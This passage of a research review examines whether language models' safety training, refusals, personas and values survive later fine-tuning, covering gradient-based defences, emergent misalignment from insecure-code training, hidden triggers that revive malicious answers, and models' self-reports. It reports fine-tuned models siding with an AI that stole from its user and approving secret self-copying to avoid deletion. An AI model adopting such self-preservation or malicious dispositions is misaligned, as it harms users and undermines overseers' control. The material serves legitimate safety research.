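For example, if s is (1, 0) and g is (−0.6, 0.8), their dot product is −0.6 and g′ is (0, 0.8). The correction removes the part of g that opposed safety and keeps the rest. To a first approximation, the step no longer raises the safety loss, although it can still do so through curvature. Alssum and colleagues used a version called A-GEM, which calculates s from stored safety examples. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the same formula but also takes a step that improves safety. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the two gradients conflict in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps, and chooses at random which one to correct so that the same goal isn't compromised every time.

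Alssum and colleagues safety-trained the base version of Llama-2 7B on 10,000 examples, half harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, on classifying film reviews or on programming. Methods that needed stored safety data received 250 examples, or 500 for programming. In the table, the "harmful" column measures harmful compliance, and the other columns measure performance on the new task.

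| Method | Harmful, mathematics | Mathematics correct | Harmful, reviews | Reviews correct | Harmful, programming | Programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
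| Refresh learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |

EWC didn't protect safety enough during mathematics training and interfered too much with programming. Learning without forgetting, which keeps the model's internal states on the customer's data close to those of the safe model, did much better without using any safety examples. Refresh learning, which combines replay with brief steps of deliberate unlearning, made the model slightly safer than DER did but reduced its accuracy on reviews by eight points.

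On these benign datasets, A-GEM was about as good as DER. Alssum and colleagues prefer DER because it also kept harmful compliance low when they replaced a tenth of the customer's data with harmful examples. After mathematics training on this mixture, harmful compliance was 2.3% with DER and 16.6% with A-GEM. Cutting DER's stored examples from 250 to 50 raised harmful compliance only to 3.5%. But the model trained with DER also refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 3.0% for Learning without Forgetting.

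The results without protection probably overstate the danger to a commercial assistant. Mathematics training had little effect on most of the finished assistants that Cao and colleagues tested, but here it led to 66% harmful compliance. A base model with 10,000 examples of safety training may be much easier to disrupt than an assistant that has had full post-training.

### Preserving safety or teaching it again

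Replayed refusals can keep harmful compliance low either by preserving the original disposition or by teaching a new one. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* separates these effects. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on programming, German summaries and science questions, one after another. During each task, they used the same 500 stored examples to train the models on the example answers, to match the original models' token scores as DER does, or to do both. The table gives averages over three task orders, and "wrongful refusals" means refusals of harmless requests written to look harmful.

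| Treatment | Mistral, harmful compliance | Mistral, wrongful refusals | Llama, harmful compliance | Llama, wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Example answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Score matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Score matching preserved the models' existing behaviour, including Mistral's willingness to help with about half of the harmful requests and Llama's habit of refusing harmless ones. It is therefore the better choice for an assistant that already behaves well. Training on example answers made Mistral far safer than it had ever been, so most of its final safety was new. A low rate of compliance with harmful requests after replay is therefore poor evidence that the original disposition survived.

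The models' internal states support this. The researchers took the average difference between each model's states for harmful and harmless prompts, then removed this direction while the model was answering. This eliminated 69% of refusals in the original Llama, 71% after fine-tuning with score matching, and only 6% after fine-tuning with example answers. Llama's refusals in the last case thus seem to depend on something other than the direction behind its original ones. The researchers looked at only one layer, so these refusals could still depend on a single direction that they did not find. The difference between the two fine-tuning methods was much smaller in Mistral.

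A company couldn't judge whether its assistant was still safe and useful from its closeness to the original direction or its performance on the new tasks. Mistral stayed closer to its original direction with score matching than with example answers, but it complied with harmful requests far more often. Scores on the three new tasks were similar under every treatment, even when Mistral refused two-thirds of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests. Raising the share of harmless examples in the stored data from 30% to 50% reduced these refusals by 11 to 15 points in the two task orders tested, but raised harmful compliance by one to six points.

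They also tested SafeLoRA, which projects a finished LoRA update onto directions taken from the difference between a base model and its assistant version. It cut Llama's harmful compliance from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised wrongful refusals from 11.1% to 43.7%. The same setting did not help Mistral, but a stricter one brought it back to about its original level in one task order, so the method seems to need adjustment for each model.

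### Is lost safety just forgetting?

Some researchers regard the loss of safety as ordinary catastrophic forgetting. On this view, refusal is a learned behavior, and later training damages it through conflicting gradients, as it damages a network's knowledge of arithmetic or facts. Methods from continual learning should then also help preserve safety, and several do.

The success of replay is weak evidence that conflicting gradients erode safety training, because teaching a model to refuse again would work whatever had made it stop refusing. A-GEM provides stronger evidence because it only removes the part of each training step that would raise the safety loss, without training the model to refuse. In the study by Alssum and colleagues, A-GEM reduced harmful compliance after mathematics training from 66.0% to 0.9%, so conflicting gradients seem to have caused most of the damage.

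The main objection is that safety may be unusually concentrated. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which pruning 3% of a model's weights caused its safety to collapse, while pruning a similar share elsewhere left its abilities intact. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradient from a single refusal example closely approximates the gradient from a whole batch, because different refusals push the model in nearly the same direction. This would explain why so few examples can repair an assistant. For instance, Guo and colleagues used only 50 safety examples to repair models they had fine-tuned on 5,000 ordinary ones.

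Concentration alone should make accidental damage rare. If safety depended on 1,000 directions in a model with 7 billion weights, a random update would have only about one part in 7 million of its squared length in those directions. Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning nevertheless reaches them because its path bends. The first steps may avoid the sensitive directions, but the gradient changes as the weights move, and the curvature of the new task's loss can turn later steps towards them. Under their assumptions, the distance moved in the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to γt², where t is training time and γ measures how strongly the curvature bends the path. The damage grows with the square of that distance, and so with

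λγ²t⁴,

where λ is the steepness of the safety loss in those directions. Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by 16.

The theory describes only early training and measures damage as a loss of probability for the right answers, so it may not predict how often a model complies with harmful requests. In the LoRA runs by Cao and colleagues, harmful compliance rose about as much in the second 25 steps as in the first. Under a t⁴ law, it would have risen 15 times as much in the second 25. Springer and colleagues also conclude that existing gradient-based defences cannot stop the drift. That criticism applies best to methods that choose the protected directions once, before training. A-GEM recalculates the safety gradient during training, and it worked well on benign data.

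Even if safety depends on few directions in a model's weights, those directions may also affect other behaviour. *LoX* (2025) proposes that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting the strongest directions of the change that safety training made to the weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, examined such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the strongest directions. This made the mathematics update more useful and the harmful update more harmful than keeping the part that lay in random directions. The strongest directions therefore seem to have a large effect on behaviour in general.

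Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data and removed the same directions from the update. Harmfulness fell no faster than when they removed random directions, but performance in mathematics fell faster. This is a serious problem for defences that block a fixed set of safety directions, because they also block useful learning. It may be less serious for A-GEM, which blocks only movement that opposes safety at a given step.

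Concentration could explain why the same process of forgetting damages refusals more than other abilities, since a small movement in a steep direction can do a lot of harm. The way developers teach refusal may cause some of the concentration. If thousands of training examples have nearly the same answer, their gradients are likely to point in nearly the same direction. Grounded answers differ from one request to the next, so training on them might spread safety over more of the network. Researchers could test this by comparing the gradients from many grounded answers with those from many stock refusals. They could then check whether safety survives fine-tuning better after the less concentrated kind of training, using models that start out equally safe.

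## Persona and values under later training

A persona affects almost every answer a model gives, while refusals matter only when a request is harmful. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to be frank, and it begins to flatter users after a company fine-tunes it on sales conversations. The fine-tuning may have erased the frank character from the weights. It may instead have switched the model to one of the many flattering characters it had learned from pretraining text. Or the model may have kept its character but started to weigh users' comfort slightly more and honesty slightly less.

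The answers could look the same in all these cases, so researchers need other evidence. If the frank character is gone, no prompt should bring it back, and the model should need as many examples to relearn it as a comparison model that never had it needs to learn it. If the model has switched characters, researchers should be able to find the flatterer in the original model, for example as a direction in its internal states that produces flattery when they strengthen it. A switch should also bring traits that the sales conversations never showed, because a character is a bundle of traits. A gradual shift in values should mainly affect choices like those in the training examples.

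*Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises the persona selection model, a theory that makes switching plausible. According to this theory, a network learns during pretraining to simulate many people, fictional characters and AI systems, and post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports part of the theory. Directions for character traits that researchers extracted from Olmo 3 early in pretraining still controlled the same traits in the finished assistant. Post-training seems to have adjusted the strength of these traits rather than created them. But post-training could still have produced the assistant's particular mix of traits.

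### Training a character on purpose

Developers shape an assistant's persona through character training, usually without publishing their methods. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released an open version of this training in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained small Llama, Qwen and Gemma assistants to adopt 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a malicious one. For each persona they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

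A larger model answered prompts while following these statements, and the assistant answered the same prompts without them. The researchers then used DPO to train the assistant to prefer the larger model's answers. Next, the assistant wrote 10,000 texts about itself, in response to requests such as one for a Wikipedia-style biography, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers fine-tuned it on all of this introspective data.

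To test whether the assistant would return to its default persona, the researchers began each conversation with an answer from the original model, then asked the trained model to "Tell me more". A separate classifier guessed which persona had written the second answer. Its F1 score, which is 1 when every guess is right, measures how recognisable the personas remained. After DPO alone, the score was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. Adding the introspective data raised the scores to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95.

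The introspective stage removed well over half of the remaining errors in each model. It also gave the models more training on their personas and some practice with long conversations, so writing about themselves may not explain the whole gain. When the researchers told the models to stop role-playing, the trained personas held up better on average than personas set by a prompt.

All this pressure came from within a conversation and left the weights unchanged. A persona that survives a bland opening answer might still fade if a company fine-tunes the model on thousands of bland answers. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone they called "bliss", then trained a series of models, each on the outputs of the one before.

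Bliss lasted for at least 20 rounds of supervised fine-tuning when there were enough examples, but the results were erratic when there were few. Superstitious optimism grew stronger over the rounds when the researchers began with 24 examples, but almost vanished when they began with 26. Each round started again from the original model, so the experiment tested whether a trait can pass through data, not whether it survives in the weights.

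In a version with DPO, the weights did carry over from round to round. Training rewarded the latest model's answers over the original model's, and traits often grew to extremes. They mostly stopped growing when the researchers restarted each round from the original model. A persona can therefore grow stronger during later training that keeps rewarding it. Neither study took a model that already had a character and trained it on unrelated material, which is what a customer would do.

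### Which stage sets a model's values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models' values through post-training. They began with four Llama and Qwen base models and asked each one 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral about the topic. A model's value on a topic is the average of these judgements,

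v = (share supporting, share neutral, share opposing),

and drift is the change in each share between two points in training. If a model goes from (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), for instance, its drift towards neutrality is 0.3. The measure treats a person who opposes immigration for economic reasons and one who opposes it for cultural reasons as having the same value.

Supervised fine-tuning changed these values quickly. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the smaller Llama model's neutral share on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the change in the first 9% of training. Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supporting share by 0.15. Both datasets are meant to teach a model to follow instructions, so a company could easily change its assistant's political stances without meaning to.

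Preference training on standard data changed values less. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal. That is fair for abortion, where support rose by 0.05 to 0.11 depending on the method, but less so for climate change, where support rose by 0.20 with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and by 0.27 with SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO. They attribute the generally small changes to the datasets, whose preferred and rejected answers usually take similar positions and differ more in style.

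Values from supervised fine-tuning last through preference training partly because typical preference data do not challenge them. One test of this explanation used 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite positions. When training preferred the supporting answers, DPO raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15 and PPO did not change it. When training preferred the opposing answers, which the model had seldom given before, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition.

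PPO had a small effect on values, probably because it penalises a model for departing from its earlier version. But DPO also anchors a model to an earlier version, and it changed values more than SimPO, which has no such anchor. An anchor alone therefore does not guarantee that values will last, just as it could not fully explain why safety lasted in Plaut's agents.

Tests of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each stage of its training suggest a larger role for preference data. The tests used nearly 44,000 questions that each made the model choose implicitly between two of 265 values. Its ranking of these values changed most during supervised training on instructions and DPO, and least during reinforcement learning. Supervised training made the model more cautious, and DPO partly reversed that. Shiromani's measurements fit this pattern, since the DPO stages of Olmo 3 changed its output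 far more than the small changes to its weights would suggest.

Some of these apparent value changes may be changes in refusal. For many of the 265 values, the answer that best expresses the value is a refusal, such as declining to reproduce a book out of respect for copyright. If a model refuses less, its respect for copyright, privacy and children's welfare will therefore all seem to weaken together. The link between these values was smaller but still present in a version of the test without refusals, so a more general tendency towards caution may connect them.

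### Narrow data, broad change

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a much larger change after fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, for example, and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

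Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect. Wrong advice had about as much effect on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, so the loss of refusal training cannot be the main cause.

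The researchers looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal states into many separate features. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining text. Ten features strongly influenced misalignment, and the most influential responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

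These results are good evidence for a switch, because the feature existed in the original model and came with behaviour that the training data did not contain. Wang and colleagues propose that a bad character is more likely to give bad advice. Training can therefore easily make bad advice more likely by strengthening that character, which also brings out its other traits.

The new character is not always coherent, though. Models that Wang and colleagues trained on different subjects misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any of these patterns. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Of the versions that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned, while others identified as aligned AI systems.

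In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suggest that the fine-tuning destabilises the assistant's character without replacing it with another coherent one. They found that training a model to recognise its own writing could prevent or reverse the misalignment. Of the prevention methods they compared, which included training on correct answers, only this one consistently reduced misalignment without making any measure worse.

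*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises another possibility, that the model loses some of its ability to keep personas apart. It proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to preserve the questionnaire answers it gives when playing various characters. If the assistant still turned malicious, that would suggest a model can switch to a malicious persona without such a collapse.

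### What a quick reversal means

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced malicious answers on the main test to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, although the misalignment came from training on code.

This recovery is more informative than the return of Llama's refusals after ten examples of refusing, because training on secure code does not teach a model how to answer a question about ruling the world. The decent answers must have come from something the model had already learned, as the biographies did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. But the test measured only malice, so the model may have returned to the character its developers had trained or to some other harmless character from pretraining. To distinguish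 these possibilities, researchers would need to check for distinctive traits of the original assistant.

The number of examples needed to reverse a model's behaviour is also weak evidence of how strong its old character was, unless the new and old answers are alike in respects such as length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behaviour, and the second round of risky advice seemed to have no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

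Later training on benign conversations may not remove a malicious persona. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models could then behave well on the standard questions but still give malicious answers when asked to answer in Python code, a format that resembled the insecure-code training.

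Mixing good and bad data from the start had a similar effect. When 90% of the examples contained insecure code and the rest were good conversations, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25% of the same questions in the code format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were malicious when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

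Like an extinguished response in an animal, the bad behaviour disappears in one setting and returns in another. A model can evidently hold both a good character and a bad one, and the prompt determines which appears. Quick reversal is therefore evidence that fine-tuning did not erase everything the good character depended on, but it does not show that the character is secure. As a further warning sign, Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, before their test detected any malicious answers.

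### How far a persona spreads

A company might accept some change within its own field if the assistant's character stayed the same elsewhere. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how an unsafe or sycophantic persona spreads from the subject of its training to other subjects. They fine-tuned five models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon families under many different settings. The results for each pair of subjects fell close to a line,

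Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where p_in is the share of answers that show the persona on the training subject and p_out is the share on another subject. Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. The slope β measures how quickly the persona spreads. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would do so for about 31% of questions on the other subject. At 84% of medical questions, the figure would be about 54%.

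For most pairs, the models lay near the same line. When the researchers used four models to predict the fifth, they explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe answers. One exception was an OLMo model in which unsafe sports advice spread to medical questions much less than in the others.

Most training settings moved a model along the line without changing its slope. A lower learning rate or a shorter run reduced the persona's spread mainly because the model learned the persona less well. Training fewer parameters with LoRA also did little to confine the unsafe persona to its subject. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the slopes for LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13.

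Choosing which layers to train did change the slope. Training only the first three layers on medical advice gave a slope of 0.63 for unsafe advice about home repairs, while training only the last three gave 0.37. The last layers gave a lower slope for all ten pairs of subjects tested with the unsafe persona, and a model could learn the medical behaviour well while spreading it less. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the models flattered users about as often on new subjects as on the training subject.

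The smooth line is consistent with both a gradual shift in values and a switch. A rate of 30% could mean that the model has become somewhat less careful in general, or that it takes on an unsafe character in three answers out of ten. The study also taught models bad behaviour and did not track a good persona through harmless training. So although updating only the last layers is a promising way to protect an assistant's character, nobody has shown that it works with ordinary customer data.

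How far a behaviour spreads may also depend on how the role a model plays during training relates to its default persona. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines this dependence and cites a case at OpenAI in which a quirk trained into one persona could surface throughout a deployed model.

### Changes that come through beliefs

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour by changing what it treats as true, including about itself. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Aaron Beck's theory, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes how people react to events, what they notice and whether they keep trying. If so, training a model only on the reactions might also teach it the belief.

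For each of six beliefs, the researchers had GPT-4o write about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who held it. They trained ten models on one belief at a time and tested them on a questionnaire about other aspects of life, including how they would cope with a problem and explain it. Before training, the models chose the reply that matched a given belief 16.7% of the time on average, which is chance. After training on that belief, they chose it between 31% and 41% of the time. Training on neutral reactions did not produce the same pattern.

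The beliefs also affected unrelated tasks. Models trained to seem incapable chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to seem capable, on factual questions that both could answer correctly. When the researchers removed that option, the two groups scored about equally well, so the models trained to seem incapable had not lost the knowledge. They also still refused 94% to 100% of harmful requests and almost never gave malicious answers. An assistant could thus become less forthcoming without any sign of it on tests of knowledge, refusal or misalignment.

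Wu and colleagues trained the models with a prompt saying that they were ordinary people talking to a counsellor. When the prompt was removed, or the models were told to be helpful assistants, between 44% and 88% of the shift in their beliefs remained. The beliefs therefore depended only partly on the prompt, but the study did not test whether later training would remove them.

New facts about the world can have a similar effect. In one experiment, Qwen3-32B was fine-tuned on 6,903 invented documents in which a research consortium concludes in 2027 that the most advanced language models are moral persons. It then answered questions about an AI agent that stole bitcoin from its user because it felt underpaid. The share of answers that sided with the agent rose from almost zero to 38%. Putting the invented finding in the prompt had a larger effect, so the change did not require fine-tuning.

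In longer conversations about AI welfare, the fine-tuned model called itself a moral person and, in one case, approved of secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion, although the invented report had covered 11 other models. In most workplace scenarios involving conflicts between people and AI systems, the model behaved much as before, perhaps because nothing in them prompted it to draw on the report. Each scenario was run only about five times, and the model's answers may partly reflect how people write about AI rights.

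*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* describes a similar change, in which a value survives but comes to cover new cases. The training documents included a premise that could lead a model concerned for moral persons to value self-preservation, though they contained no instruction to do so.

### Describing a changed character

Developers could detect such changes by asking the model if models were able to report them. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices or write insecure code without describing these habits to them, and found that the models could later describe the habits without seeing any examples. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank, is enough to produce this ability.

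In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models' self-descriptions change along with their behavior. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, then on the correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average harmfulness fell from 0.71 after the first fine-tuning to 0.43 after the second, while their ratings of their own harmfulness fell further, from 0.62 to 0.14.

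The two scales are not strictly comparable, because the researchers scored harmfulness by the worst of ten answers. But the original models, including those used for a similar test with code, averaged only 0.07 on that measure, so the retrained models' behaviour had recovered only partly. The gap was largest in the two smaller models, which described themselves as harmless again while still behaving harmfully, so a developer who relied on their self-descriptions would have overestimated the repair.

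A fine-tuned model's description of its own tendencies looks like the trait self-knowledge of amnesic patients, who can describe their characters without remembering the experiences behind them. The comparison works best with K.C., who described his character as it was after his accident, not before it. Juskenaite and colleagues proposed that people judge their traits by consulting their present inclinations, and this may also apply to models. If fine-tuning strengthens a general tendency towards risk, that tendency could lead a model both to choose the risky bet and to describe itself as "bold", without any stored record of its training.

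Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, applied a stricter test to 12 sets of models and settings. They asked each model how often it would misbehave in various situations, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects, and compared its predictions with its behaviour. The average correlation was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the model saw the exact test questions. Its answers about "capable AI agents in general" correlated slightly better with its behaviour, at 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves did so better still, at 0.35.

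D.B. could describe his own traits but not his daughter's, whereas these models seem to have information about how AI assistants generally behave but little about what distinguishes them from one another. The models also gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour when the question was about them than when it was about AI agents in general.

The two studies of models do not necessarily conflict. Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model that differed enormously in overall behaviour, while Blandfort and Pawar asked each model which situations would cause it more trouble. A model might be able to detect that it has become much more harmful without being able to predict when it will behave harmfully. Ordinary fine-tuning usually causes smaller changes than training on deliberately wrong answers, so self-description is likely to be least reliable in the cases relevant to most companies.

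Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach models about themselves by fine-tuning them on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour. K.R., the woman with Alzheimer's disease, made a similar mistake when she described herself as the person her relatives remembered.

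## Whether earlier training lasts longer

People with brain damage often lose recent memories but keep older ones. The French psychologist Théodule Ribot proposed this as a law in 1881, but *Mathematical modeling of human memory* notes that not every patient with retrograde amnesia follows it. If Ribot's law held for neural networks, what a model learned in pretraining would outlast what it learned in post-training, and developers could make a disposition last by teaching it early.

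### Old and recent memories after an injury

H.M. fits the law only roughly. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that he could not remember the death of his favourite uncle, three years before the operation. He did remember a plane ride from his childhood. But *Patient Zero* (Godwin, 2013), a review of Suzanne Corkin's book about him, says his memories from more than two years before the operation were also fragmentary.

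A review by Brown divided the memory scores of many patients by those of healthy people. Patients did about 48% as well as healthy people on the most recent decade and about 73% as well on events from four or five decades ago. Ketonis, McClelland and colleagues (2024), in *Human retrograde amnesia and memory consolidation*, doubt that this shows older memories survive better, because some of the scores covered years after the injury, when the patients could hardly form new memories. H.M. appeared to follow Ribot's law on one such test, but the pattern disappears if we count only the years before his operation.

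The ratio can also rise for older events because healthy people forget them, even if patients remember them no better than recent ones. In tests of recall for public events, healthy people's scores fell by 12 points for each decade further back, while patients' scores fell by only three. Ketonis and colleagues therefore analysed patients and healthy people separately, and included only patients whose amnesia had begun suddenly. They found that 68% of the decade-by-decade data did not fit Ribot's law, though some of this result depended on a few extreme scores for the oldest events. The patients who did fit the law tended to have damage to the hippocampus and temporal lobes, so it may hold mainly for injuries like H.M.'s.

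### Fast learning and slow learning

The usual explanation is the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland (not the McClelland of the 2024 study), Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995. According to this theory, the hippocampus replays a new experience to the cortex many times, and each replay changes the cortex slightly. Because the replays are interleaved with other experiences, the cortex can form connections that suit both the new memory and the old ones.

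They illustrated the need for interleaving by teaching a network already trained on several birds and fish that a penguin is a bird that swims and cannot fly. When they trained it on penguins alone, it learned fast but lost much of what it had learned about the other animals. Mixing penguins in with the other animals slowed the learning, but the network lost very little.

*A Mathematical Model of Forgetting and Amnesia* shows how two stores could produce Ribot's law. The strength of a memory at time t is

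r(t) = r₁(t) + r₂(t),

where r₁ is the part in the hippocampus and r₂ the part in the cortex. Suppose a month-old memory has strengths of 0.8 and 0.1, and a ten-year-old memory has strengths of 0.05 and 0.5. The recent memory is stronger, at 0.9 against 0.55. An injury that destroys the hippocampus removes r₁ from both, which leaves 0.1 for the recent memory and 0.5 for the old one.

*The Hippocampus Remains Activated over the Long Term* describes a rival to this theory, in which old memories survive because they have become more like general knowledge than memories of an event. In *Suppression of Neurotoxic Lesion-Induced Seizure Activity*, damage to the hippocampus impaired rats' fear of a place equally whether they had learned the fear one week or five weeks earlier, so time alone had not made the memory independent of the hippocampus.

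A standard language model has nothing like r₁ in its weights, so fine-tuning overwrites old material. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that simple models of overwriting predict the reverse of Ribot's law, with the oldest memories fading first. Age alone can't protect a disposition either, because an idle network does not replay what it has learned.

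The argument for interleaving does carry over. A network that alternates between two tasks can find weights that suit both, as the single unit with two weights could have. A disposition that a model learns gradually, among billions of tokens of other text, should therefore conflict less with everything else it learns than one learned in a short block at the end. Under the theory, a block at the very start of pretraining has no such advantage, because later training could overwrite it.

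### Seeing the data early

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model retains more of what it learned in post-training if it saw some of the same data in pretraining. They pretrained small models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on text about music, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. In other runs, the post-training data were instructions with answers. Some models saw a share λ of the post-training data during pretraining, scattered among the web pages. The researchers measured the loss on text the models had not seen.

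When post-training continued until the models stopped improving, λ made almost no difference to the loss on music. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, models with a higher λ had forgotten less. Two models can therefore perform equally well on release but differ in how much they forget when a customer fine-tunes them.

The models with a higher λ had also seen more music in total. In a compute-matched comparison, every model saw the same music data once, and only the split between pretraining and post-training varied. Immediately after post-training, models that had seen all the music in that stage did best. After training on chemistry, models that had seen some of the music in pretraining did better, and the best had seen some in each stage. A developer with scarce data therefore has to give up some performance on release to make the learning last.

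The researchers explain this with a network simple enough to analyse. Its response to one feature of the input is ab, the product of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second. If the right response is s, the loss is ½(ab − s)², and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η makes the changes

Δa = η b(s − ab) and Δb = η a(s − ab).

If a and b are both zero, neither can change. A network that did not begin to learn a feature in pretraining therefore cannot easily learn it in post-training, and instead adapts features it already uses for other text. Training on chemistry text uses those features too and overwrites them. If the network did learn a separate feature for music, chemistry text does not activate it, so training on that text does not change it.

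A small amount of early data can be enough for a network to learn a feature. If a share α of the pretraining data is music, a feature of strength β has an effective strength of αβ, and the network learns it if αβ exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, 1% music would be enough for a feature of strength 50. In a real network, the weights that matter are rarely exactly zero, so the barrier is probably lower than in the theory.

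Refusal may be less protected than music was. Benign fine-tuning contains no harmful requests, so it should not change a separate feature for harmfulness. This fits the finding by Cao and colleagues that probes could still detect harm. But an assistant complies in nearly every conversation, so ordinary data can still strengthen its tendency to comply until that tendency overrides refusal.

Feng and colleagues also tested two changes to post-training. One mixed 1% general web text into the music, a form of replay that protects what the model learned in pretraining. The other used dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step so it cannot depend too heavily on any of them. Both improved the trade-off between keeping the music and learning the chemistry, beyond what early exposure alone had achieved. In a model with one billion weights, replay did less for this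 trade-off but still helped preserve general knowledge. The experiments measured only how well the models predicted text, so they do not show that a value or a refusal would last longer in the same way.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a disposition in *Alignment Pretraining*. Pretraining text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that learns from them how AI systems behave might behave that way itself. To test this, the researchers trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

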